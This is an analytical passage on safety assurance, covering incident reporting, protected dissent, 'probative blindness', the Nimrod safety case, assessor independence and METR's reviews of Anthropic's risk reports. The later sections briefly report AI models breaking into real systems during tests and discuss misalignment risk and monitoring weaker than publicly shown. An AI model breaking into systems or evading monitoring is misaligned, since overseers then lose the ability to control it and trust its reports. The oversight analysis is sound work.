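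Compulsory reporting helps less if nobody enforces the deadline. Australian law requires agencies to notify the privacy regulator of serious data breaches as soon as practicable. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 notifications that Services Australia made between 2018–19 and 2024–25. The regulator received 117 of them at least 50 days after the agency became aware of the breach, which is longer than the month that OpenAI kept the agency waiting. The review of the Medicare breach recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI incidents. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November but has not yet set a reporting duty or a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

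Protected dissent lets people object without losing their jobs or prospects, and research on corporate fraud suggests why they need it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee claimed to have lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the law often offers whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, but only 14% in other industries. Other differences between industries may explain some of that gap, and few people would want to pay analysts for each missed gun they report. Still, the gap suggests that people are more likely to speak up when they risk less or gain more by doing so.

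California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) bars AI companies from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with directors and senior officers at least quarterly. The monthly updates address staff's feeling that speaking up is useless, which protection from retaliation alone does not. The law came into force only in January 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

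Direct access to the top does best in the four-level calculation but has the least research behind it. Rocha's unsent email is a warning against relying on it alone, because an engineer can have an address to write to and still feel he mustn't use it. DE&S offers two such routes, its invitation to report to any level and a separate line to its director of engineering and safety. A leader could make these easier to use by phoning someone at the working level each week to ask what worries them, so that the engineer only has to answer.

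Of the four, incident reporting has the most evidence of its limits, and protected dissent has the best evidence of the problem it addresses. No good trial shows that any of them brings more serious AI risks to the people who can act on them. Since each helps at a different point, an army with little money might start by finding out where its own warnings stop. The Medicare documents make this possible for one incident, in which the longest delay came before anyone had a warning to pass on.

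### Whether leaders would drown in warnings

A general might reply that most warnings are minor or mistaken, and that a leader who receives all of them will soon stop reading them. This is a serious objection. If people across the Army raised 200 concerns a month about AI systems, four of them grave, the general would need more than 33 hours to read them all at ten minutes each.

A competent first reader could remove most of that load. If this reader passes on 90% of the grave concerns and wrongly passes on 5% of the rest, the general receives about 13 a month, which take a little over two hours to read. Roughly one in four is grave, so they are worth reading. But the first reader would stop about five grave concerns a year. Letting people appeal to a second reader would recover some of these. If half of the people whose grave concerns were stopped appealed, and the second reader recognised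 90% of those concerns, fewer than three a year would be lost.

The British rules already filter risks in several ways. Only top risks go to the Defence Board, and DE&S does not expect a team to refer a high risk early in a project if the team sees a reasonable prospect of reducing it. That exception is sensible, but it leaves the judgement with the people whose reports Snow, Keil and Wallace found too optimistic about 40% of the time. Setting a date would help. If the drone team expects to fix the snow problem by March, it could record that date, and the risk would be referred upward automatically on 1 April unless the team had shown that the fix worked.

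Leaders can also ask for different information rather than more. A monthly list of 13 concerns would be easier to use if each entry gave the decision needed, its deadline and the name of the person who first raised the concern. The general could then ring the people who raised one or two of them and find out what the summary had left out.

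## When assurance becomes a compliance exercise

Some safety work could never produce a warning for anyone to pass up the organisation. Suppose the drone tool's contractor has to hold a winter readiness review, and does so in July by checking that every document in the file has a signature. The tool will pass whether or not it works in snow. The brigade commander, who already thought the tool was ready for January, hears only that it passed and sees no reason to reconsider.

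### Safety work that changes no belief

Rae and Alexander call this *probative blindness*. An activity is probatively blind if it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it tells them about real problems. They set three conditions:

- it is a specific piece of safety work, done at a particular time;
- somebody intends it, or believes it, to provide new information about safety;
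- it does not change what the organisation's decision makers believe.

The July review is blind in this sense because it meets all three conditions. The commander thought the tool was ready before the review and still thinks so afterwards. Treating the pass as confirmation of that belief is false assurance. A safety poster isn't blind in this sense, because nobody expects to learn anything from it, and neither is a test that nobody ran.

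To find real examples, Rae and Alexander listed every safety activity described in the official reports on four major accidents. They removed those with another explanation, such as a warning that people believed but failed to act on. The table gives one of the remaining activities from each accident.

| Accident | Safety activity | What people concluded | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787 battery failures, 2013 (no deaths) | The battery maker drove a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit | A short circuit in one cell would not spread | The maker documented only one such test, on a development battery below its maximum operating temperature |
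| Deepwater Horizon oil rig, 2010 (11 deaths) | The crew tested the well's cement seal by lowering the pressure | The seal was sound | The pressure kept rising, which should have meant failure |
| Space shuttle Columbia, 2003 (7 deaths) | Staff estimated the chance of foam loss before the previous mission | There was a 99% chance that no foam would come off that area | They left out several known losses; investigators later put the chance of a loss at about 10% |
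| Australian home insulation programme, 2009–10 (4 deaths) | Officials and consultants held risk workshops | The register covered the programme's risks | The final register omitted training and workplace safety |

Rae and Alexander use the term "double dipping" for repeating an unfavourable test until it gives a favourable result. On Deepwater Horizon, the crew attributed rising pressure during a test to a "bladder effect", in which the surrounding fluid squeezed the pipe. They then repeated the test through a smaller pipe and accepted its good reading, although the pressure in the main pipe was still high.

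The insulation workshops fit the definition less well. People had already raised the danger to untrained installers, and the workshops seem to have made officials less aware of it. The third condition therefore needs to allow for changes of belief that leave people less well informed.

The four cases show that probative blindness happens, but not how often. Rae and Alexander chose large disasters because investigators had documented them well. They did not compare these cases with safety work that succeeded, or with probatively blind work that was not followed by an accident. They accepted the investigators' account of the causes and offered their own explanations only as cautious hypotheses.

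One of their seven explanations is that attention shifts from safety to compliance. Showing that people have carried out a safety activity is much easier than showing that it made anything safer, so managers start asking whether the activity is complete. At the insulation inquiry, counsel asked the responsible minister whether it had been necessary to find out how high the residual risk was. The minister said no, because the next sentence of the briefing described how officials proposed to manage it.

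### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 systems under review are unsafe, and that reviewers pass all 900 safe ones. The chance that a passed system is safe then depends on how many of the 100 unsafe ones they also pass.

| Review | Unsafe systems passed, out of 100 | All systems passed, out of 1,000 | Chance that a passed system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
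| Reviewers pass 95% of unsafe systems | 95 | 995 | 9.5% |
| Three separate reviews, each passing 95% | 86 | 986 | 8.7% |
| Reviewers pass 20% of unsafe systems | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |
| Reviewers pass 20%, but allow four attempts | 59 | 959 | 6.2% |

The last column is *um* / (*um* + 1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of systems that are unsafe and *m* is the share of those that reviewers pass. This assumes reviewers pass every safe system. Real reviewers fail some, which makes a pass slightly weaker evidence that a system is safe.

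The weak review in the second row is almost useless, but it does harm only if people trust it. A commander who believes the reviewers catch 80% of unsafe systems will estimate a 2.2% chance that the tool is unsafe, when the real chance is 9.5%. Without a review, the commander would have known the chance was 10% and might have kept the second analyst.

Three weak reviews are not much better than one, and the 8.7% figure is based on the assumption that each set of reviewers works independently. For the Boeing 787's battery, a subcontractor used the battery maker's figures in its risk assessment. Boeing used that assessment in its own, which the US aviation regulator then reviewed, so the later reviewers mostly repeated the earlier mistake.

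The last row shows the effect of repeating a test until the system passes. If each attempt independently catches 80% of unsafe systems and the team can stop at the first pass, an unsafe system has a 59% chance of passing within four attempts (1 − 0.8⁴). There are good reasons to repeat a test, such as after fixing a fault, but the approver needs to see the failures as well as the pass.

### The Nimrod safety case

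On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel, most likely from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, had reached a very hot air duct in a bay the crew could not get to. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

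The safety case should have caught these flaws. Work on it ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

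In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), by then a judge, called the safety case "entirely outsourced". This slightly overstates it, given the project team's part. He also said that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had helped to write it, and that very few people there knew it existed. Staff there would have had trouble reading it anyway, because the full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*.

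The manual lists several errors that someone at Kinloss could probably have corrected in a few minutes:

- The safety case relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the bay, which had neither.
- It assumed that the hot duct was in use only while the engines started, but crews routinely used it throughout the flight.
- It put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours. By 2006 there was a leak about once a fortnight.

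If that rate applied to a whole aircraft, the fleet would have had to fly about 26 million hours a year to leak that often, which would take almost 3,000 Nimrods flying day and night.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard at the duct, number H73, was both open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports, and the Ministry's team later rated H73 "tolerable".

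Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Nobody can prove that, but it is plausible because the hazard was already on the list and someone only had to investigate it.

He criticised named individuals in all three organisations, but also a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In the calculation's terms, everyone thought *u* was close to zero, so nobody worried that *m* was close to one. The Ministry's logistics organisation was also trying to cut its output costs by 20% in those years, as described in the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*. Anyone who found an expensive fault would have had to ask for money while managers were looking for savings.

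### The proposal for "risk cases"

Haddon-Cave listed a dozen shortcomings in military safety cases generally. Some used obscure language or gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He thought some reports were made long to justify an invoice or to have a "thud factor". The authors were often consultants with little practical knowledge of the aircraft. Three faults did most to separate the work from decisions: authors set out to argue that the aircraft was safe, auditors checked the process instead of the argument, and the finished document stayed on a shelf.

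He recommended renaming safety cases *risk cases*, to remind people that they were managing risk and not assuming safety. A risk case should follow six principles, abbreviated as SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. The "home-grown" principle would require the biggest change, because the armed services or their regulator would have to write and maintain each case themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft.

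Haddon-Cave also agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". They wanted it to concentrate on decisions about accepting risks and spending money to reduce them. For the drone tool, the safety case would open with the proposal to fly it over snow and the price of winter retraining, before any claim that the tool is safe.

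Haddon-Cave's new name for the safety case didn't catch on. The Military Aviation Authority, which now regulates British military flying, still says "safety case", and Rae and Alexander thought that renaming a common practice would cause confusion. They agreed with the point behind the change, that people who set out to demonstrate safety make different choices from people who set out to investigate it. His criticisms have lasted better, and ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, includes them in its guide for inspectors. But the Military Aviation Authority found that safety cases were "all too often" still just a store of evidence, with no coherent argument connecting it.

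Safety cases were partly meant to stop organisations from treating safety as a matter of compliance. Before 1974, British safety law consisted largely of detailed rules that officials wrote after accidents and that could not keep up with technology. Safety cases made operators responsible for identifying their own risks. But by 2005, the Nimrod team was treating its safety case as another form to complete. The same can happen to any reporting format, including a well-designed system card.

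### The same faults in AI assurance

The best recent evidence on British defence is *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), a CETaS study supported by Imperial College London. The researchers held 15 interviews with officials and companies between August and October 2025.

Researchers found that some people see AI assurance as an onerous "box-ticking" exercise, while others assume that any system the government has bought is already assured and therefore safe. One interviewee said that colleagues in defence value assurance less than "running toward delivery". Organisations with less expertise are more likely to leave most of their testing to contractors, and buyers often lack the knowledge to judge what those contractors offer.

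One official hoped for a system in which the government sets the criteria, companies test against them, and the government then validates the result itself or through a third party. Its structure is similar to the Nimrod arrangement, in which the manufacturer did the analysis, an adviser checked it and the Ministry signed it off. The new system would work better only if the validators ran some tests of their own, or at least read the reports. Outsourcing is only part of the problem, since outside testers at the National Physical Laboratory found the bias in the police's face searches.

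The study's fifteen interviews can show that these attitudes exist, but not how common they are. Karner and colleagues were studying how to expand the assurance market, so they asked about supply and demand and did not inspect assurance files or count the decisions that assurance had changed. Market growth would not show whether assurance changes decisions either, because companies can sell a weak review as easily as a strong one.

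The GovAI Coalition, a US group of more than 600 public bodies, asks AI suppliers to complete a "FactSheet" of 23 open questions about their products. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. Public bodies wanted the FactSheets to help them assess risk, but suppliers often treated the form as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. The answers often lacked the detail on design and evaluation that buyers need.

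The coalition's reviewers mainly check whether a FactSheet is complete, not whether it is accurate. Haddon-Cave made the same complaint about auditors. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful for starting a conversation. A city official who reads that a product is "highly accurate" can at least ask whose data the supplier tested it on. The researchers did not compare purchases made with and without a FactSheet, so they do not know whether the forms changed what anyone bought.

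Making a form compulsory may not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 2024 research finding that few employers had published the required audit summaries, and that the published ones varied widely in method. Canadian federal agencies must complete an impact assessment when they deploy automated decision systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI, notes that how well such assessments work depends on institutions' incentives and on how institutions carry out the assessments.

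Some audits have clearly changed what people believed. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes the Gender Shades study, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested facial analysis systems on a diverse set of faces and found severe differences in accuracy. It also describes audits that revealed the discriminatory effect of an algorithm at DUO, the Dutch student finance agency. The agency acknowledged the problem, and a minister apologised in 2024. But in both cases the systems were already in use, so the audits came too late to influence the decision to deploy them.

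The same paper points out that better examples are hard to find because when an audit before release works, developers usually fix the problem before the public hears of it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is unusual because the company announced it. Public evidence therefore probably makes AI assurance look worse than it is, just as a study of accidents mostly finds safety work that failed.

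These studies provide some evidence of three of the Nimrod faults: assuming safety, checking process and depending on contractors. There is less evidence on whether users know about the assurance. The closest parallel to the Kinloss crews may be the British police investigators who did not know that a face match was intelligence, not evidence.

### The case for compliance

People also broke the rules in the Nimrod case. Haddon-Cave found that the project team did not follow its own safety management plan or properly appoint an independent safety adviser. QinetiQ's sign-off went against regulations and standards, and full compliance would at least have meant that someone read the reports.

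Compliance sets a minimum standard, which is most useful where expertise is scarce. A small team that has never thought about snow will think about it if it has to state on a form which seasons its tests covered. Some of Karner and colleagues' interviewees said JSP 936 had been useful for "anchoring and orientating" discussions of assurance, although they wanted more detail.

It also creates a record. GCHQ's Bailo software stores each AI model with a model card, which goes through a technical review and a policy review. One interviewee called this kind of documentation "incredibly helpful" in a highly regulated field. A record also helps after a failure. The Nimrod file listed H73 as open, so Haddon-Cave could show that the warning was visible to anyone who checked the file.

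The third benefit is that rules protect the person who says no. The brigade commander can more easily dismiss an engineer who says "I'm not comfortable with this update" than one who says "the rules require a test after every update, and we haven't done one". The rule makes the refusal less personal and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Columbia's engineers, by contrast, had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. This protection is hard to measure because a refusal that prevents an accident leaves little trace.

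Haddon-Cave's first recommendation on safety cases was that the Ministry should keep them in a slimmer form. In his speech, he called them "invaluable" when people use them properly.

There is less evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, says that the major accidents that used to recur in the North Sea oil industry have ceased since it adopted safety cases. The regulations date from 1992, 29 years before the paper. If such accidents had previously happened once a decade on average, the chance of 29 years without one would be about 6% even if the underlying risk had not changed. If they had happened once every 15 years, it would be about 14%. Even if the improvement is real, better equipment or other reforms after Piper Alpha may have caused some of it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* finds many more examples of ineffective use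 than of good practice, and *Safety Cases* treats their effectiveness as an open research question.

Compliance can also make things worse. Zotov describes a regulation that seemed sensible but was counter-productive, because operators would have done much better to concentrate the available water where it mattered. A fixed rule works best against a danger that the people who wrote it understood, and AI systems keep producing new dangers.

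These problems are a reason to change what counts as completing the forms, not to abolish them. The entry "Winter testing: yes" can be true even if the tool failed every winter test. Entering the share of vehicles missed in snow, the number of scenes tested and the date takes slightly longer, but nobody can do it properly without learning something about the risk.

### How to tell whether assurance changes decisions

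Rae and Alexander suggest asking how often safety activities lead to significant changes in a design or operation. An organisation could start by counting how many of last year's reviews led someone to restrict, delay, alter or cancel a system.

A long run of passes is a warning sign. If one system in ten is unsafe and reviewers catch 80% of those, they should fail about 8% of what they see. They would pass 36 systems in a row only about 5% of the time. Reviewers who catch 5% of unsafe systems would pass all 36 about 83% of the time. So 36 straight passes suggest either that the reviewers are weak or that the systems are safer than assumed.

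Planting faults would help to distinguish reviewers who catch most flaws from those who catch few. Someone could give the reviewers five realistic fake files, each with a serious flaw. Reviewers who catch 80% of flaws would miss all five about once in 3,000 tests, while reviewers who catch 5% would do so 77% of the time. The reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not when, and somebody must remove the fake files before anyone acts on them.

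The number of changes can be misleading. It may be low because developers fix problems while preparing for review, so the count should include those fixes too. Reviewers may also inflate it by asking for trivial changes, and they certainly will if managers set a target.

Other checks would take an afternoon:

- Was the decision still open when the results arrived, and was there time and money to act on a bad one?
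- Did someone write down what would count as failure before the test began?
- Does the file still contain the failed tests, along with the reasons for repeating them?
- Do the analysts on the night shift know that the assurance case exists, and has any of them ever corrected it?
- Can the person who accepted the risk name the most serious open hazard without looking it up?

It also helps to check whether anyone has ever reopened an assurance case. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, argues that audits should help to settle who does what at the start and which changes require a reassessment. A new model, a different prompt or wider permissions can alter the behaviour that an earlier decision relied on. Approval can also be limited to certain tasks. An employer might let the model assess candidates' qualifications but leave exceptions to its staff, and a brigade might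 let the drone tool choose which video analysts watch first but not let it put anything on the map. If the drone tool has had six updates since its approval and nobody has reconsidered any of those limits, the brigade is probably relying on an assurance case for software it no longer uses.

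## How close to the decision an assessor can be

An assessor in the brigade headquarters would probably know about all six updates to the drone tool. She would also know that the enemy parks guns in barns, and could object to a plan before the staff had spent a month on it. But she would eat with the people whose plan she was judging, and the commander might write her annual appraisal. An assessor in a distant office has no such ties, but he may hear of the plan only a week before it starts, when hardly anything less than a disaster would stop it.

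### Four kinds of independence

People often call an assessor independent because another organisation employs them. That leaves open how much the people under assessment control:

- **Reporting line:** who receives the findings, and who can edit them or hold them back.
- **Budget:** who pays for the tests.
- **Information:** who decides what the assessor sees.
- **Career:** who decides the assessor's pay, promotion, next posting or next contract.

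An assessor can lack any one of these while having the other three, as the table shows for the drone tool.

| Independence missing | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Reporting line | Her report goes only to the brigade commander, who leaves out the snow warning when briefing the division |
| Budget | The drone programme has to pay for a winter trial, and its manager says there is no money |
| Information | The contractor chooses which video she may test the tool on |
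| Career | She leaves the Army next year and hopes to work for the contractor |

Problems with the reporting line or the budget usually leave a trace, such as an unedited report or a refused request for money. Career pressure may leave none, because the assessor never writes the awkward sentence. A lack of information is also hard to see from outside, because the organisation chart looks right. Independence doesn't guarantee effort. The adviser on the Nimrod safety case belonged to a separate company but approved the work without reading the manufacturer's reports.

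### Three lines of defence

British defence deals with the conflict by having people at different distances from an activity check it. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Volume 1 Defence Safety Management System (Framework)* (2023) takes this arrangement, the "three lines of defence", from the Treasury's guide to risk management. *JSP 815 Annex H Audit Manual* (2026) gives the current definitions, which might apply to the drone tool as follows.

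| Line | For the drone tool | What they can see | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: the people who carry out the activity check themselves | The brigade's analysts and officers | Daily mistakes, the weather, shortcuts on the night shift | Assumptions that everyone in the brigade shares |
| Second: the people who oversee the activity check it separately | Safety staff elsewhere in the Army | Patterns across brigades | Whatever brigades leave out of their reports |
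| Third: people wholly outside that part of defence check it | Auditors from the Defence Safety Authority | Whether the Army's own checks work | Anything outside their sample or after their visit |

In the 2023 framework, people inside each organisation carried out its annual second-line assessment. The Army's overseers would therefore be independent of the brigade, but not of an Army that had promised ministers it would field the tool by spring.

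Third-line auditors are formally the most independent, but they depend on their hosts for much of what they see. The Ministry of Defence advises the leader of most audits to make a first visit at least three months ahead. The organisation under audit arranges the programme, and auditors normally have an escort, for safety and to save time. These rules are sensible on a base that holds weapons, but three months is long enough for a brigade to start keeping proper records of second sightings, and an analyst may be less candid with a major standing beside the auditor. Auditors could avoid some of this by choosing records at random from the months before they gave notice.

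The timing also suits equipment that changes slowly. Officials submit each year's programme of second- and third-line audits for approval by the end of the December before, and can add more audits after an incident. If the drone contractor issues an update every two months, an audit done in March could be five versions out of date by the following February. Only the first line is present for every update, which is a good reason to put someone with assessment skills close to it.

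### What NASA did after Columbia

The engineers who worried about Columbia's wing were close to the programme and understood the danger, but the managers who could have requested images of it were also responsible for the launch schedule. The Columbia inquiry therefore recommended an independent technical authority. It would control the shuttle's technical standards, rule on every request to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

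At first NASA followed this advice fairly closely. It made its chief engineer the head of the new authority, and he delegated decisions to named senior engineers called technical warrant holders. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA replaced the warrant holders with an arrangement closer to the projects. A project's chief engineer now works beside the project manager but answers to the engineering leadership of the NASA centre. Safety staff have a separate, similar reporting line. When the engineer and the manager cannot agree, the engineer can take the dispute up level by level, as far as the administrator.

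In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, used the right to dissent. They declared themselves "no-go" for the next flight of Discovery because foam could still come off part of the fuel tank. Griffin decided to launch anyway. The two men recorded their objections but did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely.

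The landing is little evidence that Griffin was right, because a flight with a one in 100 chance of disaster would still land safely 99 times in 100. But the process was much better than in 2003. Before accepting the risk, Griffin had heard the objection from two senior people whose job was to make it, and he knew what he was overruling. They had the authority to be heard but not to veto the flight, which is less than the inquiry seems to have wanted.

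### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, has one of the strongest reporting lines of any assessor. Congress created it in 1983 because many members doubted that the armed services could judge their own weapons fairly. Its director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, not to the services that buy the weapons.

In late May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive). He also ended its contractor support and put the total saving at more than $300 million a year. Even if each of the 48 lost posts had cost $300,000 a year, they would account for less than $15 million of that. Nearly all the rest must have come from other cuts, presumably to the contractors who did much of the office's analysis, so the office probably lost a larger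 share of its capacity than of its staff.

Hegseth wrote in his memo that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and that these slowed the delivery of weapons. The work does overlap to some extent, because each service's own testers run most operational tests, while DOT&E approves their plans and reports on the results. Critics replied that the office exists to provide this second look, since a service's testers answer to leaders who want the weapon. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that such a small staff might not be able to oversee critical programmes. He also said that the decision appeared to be a reaction to legally required oversight.

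The cut removed much of the office's budget but left its reporting line unchanged. The director can still tell Congress that a weapon doesn't work, but first needs people to plan the tests and read the data. The office still published its annual report in 2026, but the need for testing is growing. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the narrow AI systems the Pentagon has fielded for years do one task and stay fixed, while generative models do many tasks and change constantly, so one test before deployment is no longer enough. It may take years to find out whether the smaller office misses faults that the larger one would have caught.

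### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The people who decide on a release at an AI company usually also hold most of the evidence about it. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, review its risk reports on terms that changed over the year.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The argument relied partly on a small survey of how staff used the models, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to change the public report, so the review seems to have improved the written argument but not to have altered any decision about the model.

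In August, Anthropic raised its rating of a different risk, misalignment in high-stakes settings, from very low to low. Misalignment here means a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, and Claude is about the least independent assessor possible.

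Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

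This is weaker support than "METR agreed" might suggest. An argument from limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable, so the next release needs a new argument. The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

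Anthropic did not use its veto or its right to redact. Its comments led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to employees', and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and can publish its findings without a company veto.

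The first results came on 5 November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators saw a private version of the August report and extensive other data. They agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in mid-July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the supporting evidence.

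In October the reviewers saw little and published everything they wrote. They saw far more in November but could publish much less of the evidence. This matters less to Anthropic's own leaders, who can read the redacted passages, than to a government or a customer, who has to trust METR's judgement. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues against relying on such trust. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own views. Otherwise, she writes, it is very hard to tell whether an evaluator did a good job, and easier for a company to choose a friendly one. She accepts that trade secrets make complete openness impossible.

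Gyges (2026), an outside critic, goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the industry and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the new terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the complaint. But Anthropic chose to grant the access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks, but the comparison is weak on this point because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

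The objection about numbers is also serious. After its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. Six people spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 14 years. Outside evaluators therefore have to rely on samples and search tools, some of which the company may have built.

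Even so, outsiders can change what insiders find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which models had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August, before METR had looked at anything, because assembling transcripts to share with METR meant working out what a complete set would contain. The gap led them to the fourth break-in.

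### Embedded, separate or both

Some invented figures can help compare the designs. Suppose an embedded assessor notices 80% of serious flaws but, under pressure from colleagues, tells the decision maker about only 60% of those. A separate assessor notices 40% and reports 95% of them. The decision maker would then hear about 48% of serious flaws from the embedded assessor and 38% from the separate one.

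| Design | Notices | Reports | Flaws that reach the decision maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully embedded | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Fully separate | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Embedded, with a protected right to report upward | 80% | 85% | 68% |
| One embedded and one separate, working independently | – | – | 68% |

On these figures, the embedded assessor does better than the separate one if she reports at least 48% of what she notices. Full separation is better only if insiders under pressure withhold more than half of what they notice, or if outsiders notice much more than 40%. Both are possible. The National Physical Laboratory's testers, for example, were outsiders who could measure the bias in face searches without knowing much about police work.

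Embedded assessors also tend to hear about problems while there is time to fix them. If retraining the drone tool for winter takes four months, a warning in September could lead to a better tool in January. If the warning comes in December, the commander has to restrict the tool or go without it.

The strongest evidence against full embedding comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to examine its supervision. His 2009 report described a culture of excessive deference to the banks, including among the supervisors who worked on their premises. These supervisors had legal powers, public salaries and a separate employer, but they depended on the banks for information and had to work with the same bankers every day.

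Full separation has a different weakness. An assessor who arrives at the end sees what the team has prepared, and the team has little reason to volunteer more. The three months' notice before a British audit has some of this effect because it gives the team time to prepare. A separate assessor is most useful for questions that don't need local knowledge, such as whether the tool meets a fixed standard on images the contractor has never seen.

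The mixed design combines early involvement with a separate right to report upward, like the one NASA's chief engineers have. It can fail if analysts start to treat the assessor as an informer and hide their mistakes. She might then notice only 50% of flaws instead of 80%. Even if she reported 85% of those, only about 43% of all flaws would reach the decision maker, fewer than if she had no right to report upward. Letting the team see each finding first and reply within a few days would help, as long as the team can't edit or delay the finding.

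For the drone tool, the rules might be:

- The assessor joins the team before it writes the test plan.
- The division, not the brigade, writes her appraisal and chooses her next posting.
- She controls a small test budget that the drone programme cannot cut.
- Her findings go to the brigade commander and the division in the same words.
- Someone who did not help to design the controls makes the final assessment.

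The last rule is there because early advice creates its own bias. An assessor who proposed the second analyst in March will find it awkward to write in October that the analyst catches nothing. In its audit manual, the Ministry of Defence says that auditors often act partly as consultants and warns them not to compromise their independence. A brigade could borrow an assessor from another brigade for a week to do this final check.

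To avoid another unsent email like Rodney Rocha's, the division could ask the assessor for a short report every month, whether or not anything is wrong. Sending one would then be routine, and the brigade would have no reason to take it as an accusation.
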